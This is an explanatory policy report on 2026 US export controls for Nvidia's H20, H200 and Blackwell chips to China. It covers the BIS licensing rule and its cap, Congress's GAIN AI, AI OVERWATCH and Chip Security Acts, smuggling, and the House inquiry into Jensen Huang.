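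Chinese developers still want Nvidia's products. The Straits Times reported in September that leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more Chinese chips to run them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia delivers them, it will earn far more from these cards than it did from licensed H200s. That supports Moolenaar's view that the United States can keep Chinese customers without selling them its stronger chips, and also shows why he wanted a cap on quantity.

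### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 BIS rule covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but only models already on sale in the United States. An exporter has to certify that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that the military and security services will not get the chips or use them remotely. Kessler said in the BIS announcement that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the terms.

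The rule also limits shipments of each chip to 50 percent of the number sold for use in the United States. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calculated the limit for the H200 from an estimate that Nvidia has sold two million of them in total (CNAS, 2026). If American customers bought 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million, China could buy 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s.

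Khawam describes the amount the cap allows as roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate puts it closer to one year of Huawei's production, but that includes chips with foreign memory. Huawei's production falls to the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s if only chips whose memory could come from Chinese suppliers are counted, and by that measure the cap allows nearly two years of output.

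The cap will not rise much for the H200, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. But BIS could extend the same formula to Blackwell or Rubin without new legislation, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. The cap, set at half of American sales, would then be much larger. In 2026 it hardly mattered, because Beijing reportedly planned to let in fewer than 200,000 chips.

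Critics doubt that anyone can enforce the ban on military use. Egan and Sanders saw "significant verification challenges", because a company can move chips or share access to them once they are inside China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calls it "nearly impossible" to verify who is using them. The 10 buyers that Washington approved also include Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a "Chinese Military Company".

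### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Moolenaar used Nvidia's own records to argue that the certifications would fail. In a January 28, 2026 letter for the House China committee, he wrote that documents the company had given the committee showed Nvidia staff helping DeepSeek train its V3 model more efficiently on H800 chips. He quoted the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its business customers.

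These quotations don't show how much Nvidia contributed. DeepSeek used both the phrase and the figure to describe its own work in its public technical report on V3 from December 2024, so Nvidia's staff may have been repeating them. The records could contain stronger evidence of what the engineers did, but Moolenaar did not quote any.

Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the Chinese military. He wrote that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time, that no public information identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer. Military procurement records later showed Chinese forces adopting DeepSeek's models, including in military hospitals and units that plan defence mobilisation. He concluded that if Nvidia could not foresee this, no exporter could honestly certify that its chips would never serve the military.

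Huang told CNN in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about the Chinese military using American chips, because it would not rely on technology that Washington could cut off. That argument is reasonable for chips in the military's own computers, but it doesn't address the DeepSeek case, in which a civilian company trained a model on Nvidia chips and published it. The military could then download the model and run it on any suitable chips, including Chinese ones.

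Checking who holds the chips cannot prevent that. Moolenaar asked Commerce for guidance that would stop the military from getting "the type of access" it had gained from DeepSeek. Taken literally, this would exclude any buyer that publishes its models, including Alibaba, another of the approved companies. Moolenaar accepted that strict enforcement might end H200 exports to China, so his position on this chip is close to McGuire's.

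### Smuggled chips

The H800s in the DeepSeek case are evidence about a chip that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China. Smuggling is a separate problem, because smugglers do not apply for licences or certify anything. Moolenaar also cited a December 2025 report that DeepSeek was training on banned chips. That report shows that Chinese developers want more computing power than they can buy legally, but not what licensed buyers do with their chips.

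The H200s that entered mainland China through intermediaries in 2026 are harder to classify. Reuters' sources said the quantities were small but did not say whether the chips came from licensed stock or whether the final buyers had US approval. Some of these shipments may have evaded Beijing's import limits without evading American controls.

Prices suggest that smuggling has not met demand. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with the banned Blackwell chips. The Straits Times reported that smugglers were still getting Nvidia's most advanced chips into China, but only in "modest quantities".

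## The attempts in Congress to limit the sales by law

The House China committee's letters left every decision with the administration. But the president's power to control exports comes from statutes, and members of Congress made two main attempts to change them. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. The AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026 would ban sales of the most advanced chips and give Congress a chance to object to others. Neither had become law by early December 2026, but a version of the second was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill.

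### The GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. According to the legal briefing site Mondaq, the act's central requirement was that companies applying to export advanced chips certify that US customers had priority. The Senate passed the measure on October 9, 2025, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it.

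With Nvidia barely able to meet American demand, the requirement to serve American buyers first might have left few chips for China. But it would have limited exports of each chip less as the chip aged. American buyers have already moved on from the H200, so the requirement would now hold back few H200 exports.

Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the measure, and congressional negotiators removed it from the final bill. Banks later said in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the measure's core principles had gone into the January 2026 licensing rule, which ties exports to American sales. However, the administration can rewrite that rule at any time, which it could not have done with a statute.

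### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Moolenaar cosponsored. Mast's committee approved it on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. In the House China committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026), Moolenaar called the vote "a critical step toward protecting America's technological edge".

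Khawam explains that the approved text divides advanced chips into two groups. The H200 is a "covered" chip. Before licensing its sale to China, the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. Top Blackwell chips are "restricted". Commerce would have to refuse every application to sell them to China, and the president could not waive the ban.

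Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced their own version on April 30. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), starts the restricted group at a total processing performance of 21,000, above the H200's 15,832. The H20 falls below even the lower processing threshold for the covered group, but the bill also covers data-centre chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1.4 terabytes per second, and the H20 has 4.0. Commerce could therefore still license both of the chips whose sale Moolenaar had opposed, after notifying Congress.

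Both versions also include a rule meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits. Commerce would have to refuse any data-centre chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, if its processing performance reached 4,800, or a lower figure for denser chips. This makes the bill stricter on new chips than Moolenaar's SCALE Act, which, with Huawei's 910C as the benchmark, would allow a new Nvidia chip with a processing performance of about 13,000. But the SCALE Act would rule out the H200, which the AI OVERWATCH Act would allow. The AI OVERWATCH Act's rule for new chips also has no bandwidth limit, so Nvidia could apply to sell a successor to the H20 with the same modest processing speed and even faster memory.

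Both versions would cancel existing licences for covered chips and require Commerce to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The Senate bill requires this strategy to estimate China's chip production in 2026 and 2027 and to judge whether access to American chips would lead China to make fewer of its own. Moolenaar and the White House disagreed about these questions. But the Senate bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could keep the freeze short by submitting it quickly.

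Some members wanted an outright ban on H200 sales, and Democrat Gregory Meeks had introduced one in December 2025. He still voted for Mast's bill because it would "delay those sales and allow for congressional review", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The committee rejected, along party lines, a Democratic amendment stating that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Mast personally opposed the sales but argued that the amendment would disregard the conditions his bill placed on the sales.

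### Why Congress would rarely block a sale

A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president, who would probably veto one against a sale his own administration had approved. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so 34 senators could uphold the veto even if the rest of Congress opposed the sale.

Mast borrowed this procedure from the law on arms sales. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, and that none has blocked a sale.

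Congress has had more influence over arms sales through an informal step. The State Department tells the relevant committees about a planned sale in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a senior member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not create such a step, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the law. Even for arms sales, the step depends on the administration's goodwill. In February 2025, the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in sales to Israel despite a committee's objection.

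Congress would still learn much from the notices that it has struggled to find out. Under the Senate bill, Commerce would have to send the committees each proposed licence, with the number of chips, the buyer, the conditions and the analysis behind the decision. Moolenaar had asked for much of this in his letters.

The Senate bill relies on certifications that Commerce would have to make 30 days before approving a licence, and it has no procedure for a joint resolution. Commerce would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly. That would be hard to certify for Tencent, given its Defense Department listing.

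The Commerce Department would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the US lead over China in total installed processing power. Read literally, this requirement would rule out every H200 sale, because each chip sent to China narrows the lead a little. Officials who wanted to approve sales could argue that only a substantial loss counts as harm.

### Presidential authority and lost markets

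Sacks opposed the House bill. He shared a post on X complaining that it would handicap Trump's ability to position the country against China, and added "Correct". Other critics argued that the bill intruded on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs.

The constitutional objection is weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and the president controls exports under authority that Congress has delegated. Congress has taken back some of that authority before. Khawam recounts that in the fiscal 1999 defence act, Congress responded to fears about technology reaching China by moving control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

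The practical objections are stronger. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted any congressional review to come at the start of the licensing process, so that it would not delay chip production. Khawam objects that a fixed ban could remain law long after the reasons for it had gone. He would prefer notice and review for the most advanced chips too. But the record on arms sales suggests that this would leave the decision on Blackwell with the president.

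Khawam estimates that the ban on future chips would shut chipmakers out of a market worth tens of billions of dollars. Mast replied that the chips concerned "the future of military warfare" and that he would have no business interfering if they were only for video games.

How much a ban would cost Nvidia also depends on Beijing, which has kept most licensed H200s out of mainland China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, so a ban would barely change its current forecasts. But it would rule out the Blackwell sales that Beijing may have been holding out for.

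In return, the bill would let approved American cloud companies send advanced chips to most other countries without a licence, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips. Under the Senate text, an approved company could not put most of its computing power abroad, and owners based mainly in China or the other listed countries could hold no more than 10 percent of the company.

### From separate bills to the defence bill

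The president could veto a separate chip bill, so its supporters turned again to the NDAA, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

In July 2026, Banks announced that the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA would include the AI OVERWATCH Act. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco) lists two companion measures in the same package of amendments: the Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict foreign companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Moolenaar's SCALE Act was not among them. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The Senate then delayed the whole defence bill. On July 23, it withdrew the motion to begin considering the bill (BillTrack50, 2026).

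The AI OVERWATCH Act had changed by the time it reached the defence bill:

| | House committee text, January 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Defence bill version, as described in July and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Blackwell chips | Banned | Banned | Banned for 18 months |
| H200 | 30 days' notice; Congress may pass a joint resolution | 30 days' notice, with certifications | Certifications; a 30-day period in which Congress could block a licence |
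| Existing licences | Cancelled | Cancelled | No cancellation in Banks's summary |

None of the three versions bans H200 sales, and the last appears to be the weakest. Banks says it would put into law the January 2026 licensing rule, which allows H200 sales case by case. According to his summary, Commerce would have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply, break existing limits on who may use the chips, or help unauthorised users reach them remotely. The summary does not mention the April bill's test of aggregate compute. Commerce has already licensed H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies under similar conditions, so it could probably make these certifications too.

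The Blackwell ban is also shorter than the limits in the House text, which would have stayed fixed for at least two years after the administration submitted its strategy. Khawam expected that period to cover most of Trump's remaining term. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office.

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that reach China without a licence. It would require a way to check where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. A computer at a known location can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is near where it should be, but not who is using it.

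The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's engineers may have disagreed. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said that company representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account. But on November 30 the company announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its own chip-tracking software.

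### The inquiry into Nvidia

Support for the chip measures grew in November, when Huang resigned. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) cites reports that the US government believes an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, spied for China. Huang had a personal connection to the executive. Moolenaar wanted to know whether chips had been diverted to China and whether Chinese intelligence had influenced US policy through Huang, whom he called "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls".

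Huang was back as chief executive by the end of the month, after Trump vouched for him. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators were also examining whether chips had been illegally rerouted.

The House China and Foreign Affairs committees questioned Huang under oath on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the interview, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He would not say whether he stood by the earlier statement and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. He could not recall how many chips the company had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the customer or why it had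 stopped selling to it. He said Teter was responsible for export compliance.

Huang also told the committees that he did not know of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips and would defer to the government on military matters. This statement weakens his July 2025 assurance that Americans need not worry about such use.

The two chairmen released the transcript on December 4 and called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. The House China committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights testimony, selected by the chairmen, in which Huang agreed that smuggling needs to be fought and that advanced chips need strong licensing rules. Neither committee's summary gives evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Chinese intelligence shaped the H20 or H200 decisions. The case for the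 Chip Security Act does not depend on either allegation, because Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### The position in early December 2026

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Bloomberg expected the final text within days.

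The agreement, as Faisal describes it, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and leave H200 sales to case-by-case licensing. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The sponsors had until January, when control of Congress was due to change hands and any bill that had not passed would have to start again. The GAIN AI Act had also reached this stage a year earlier, before negotiators removed it.

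Trump's position on the agreement was unclear. His White House had opposed the GAIN AI Act, and Sacks had opposed the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Banks presented the new version as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", and it does match Trump's earlier decision to bar Blackwell sales but allow H200 sales to approved customers. Signing it would mainly prevent him from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks before mid-2028.
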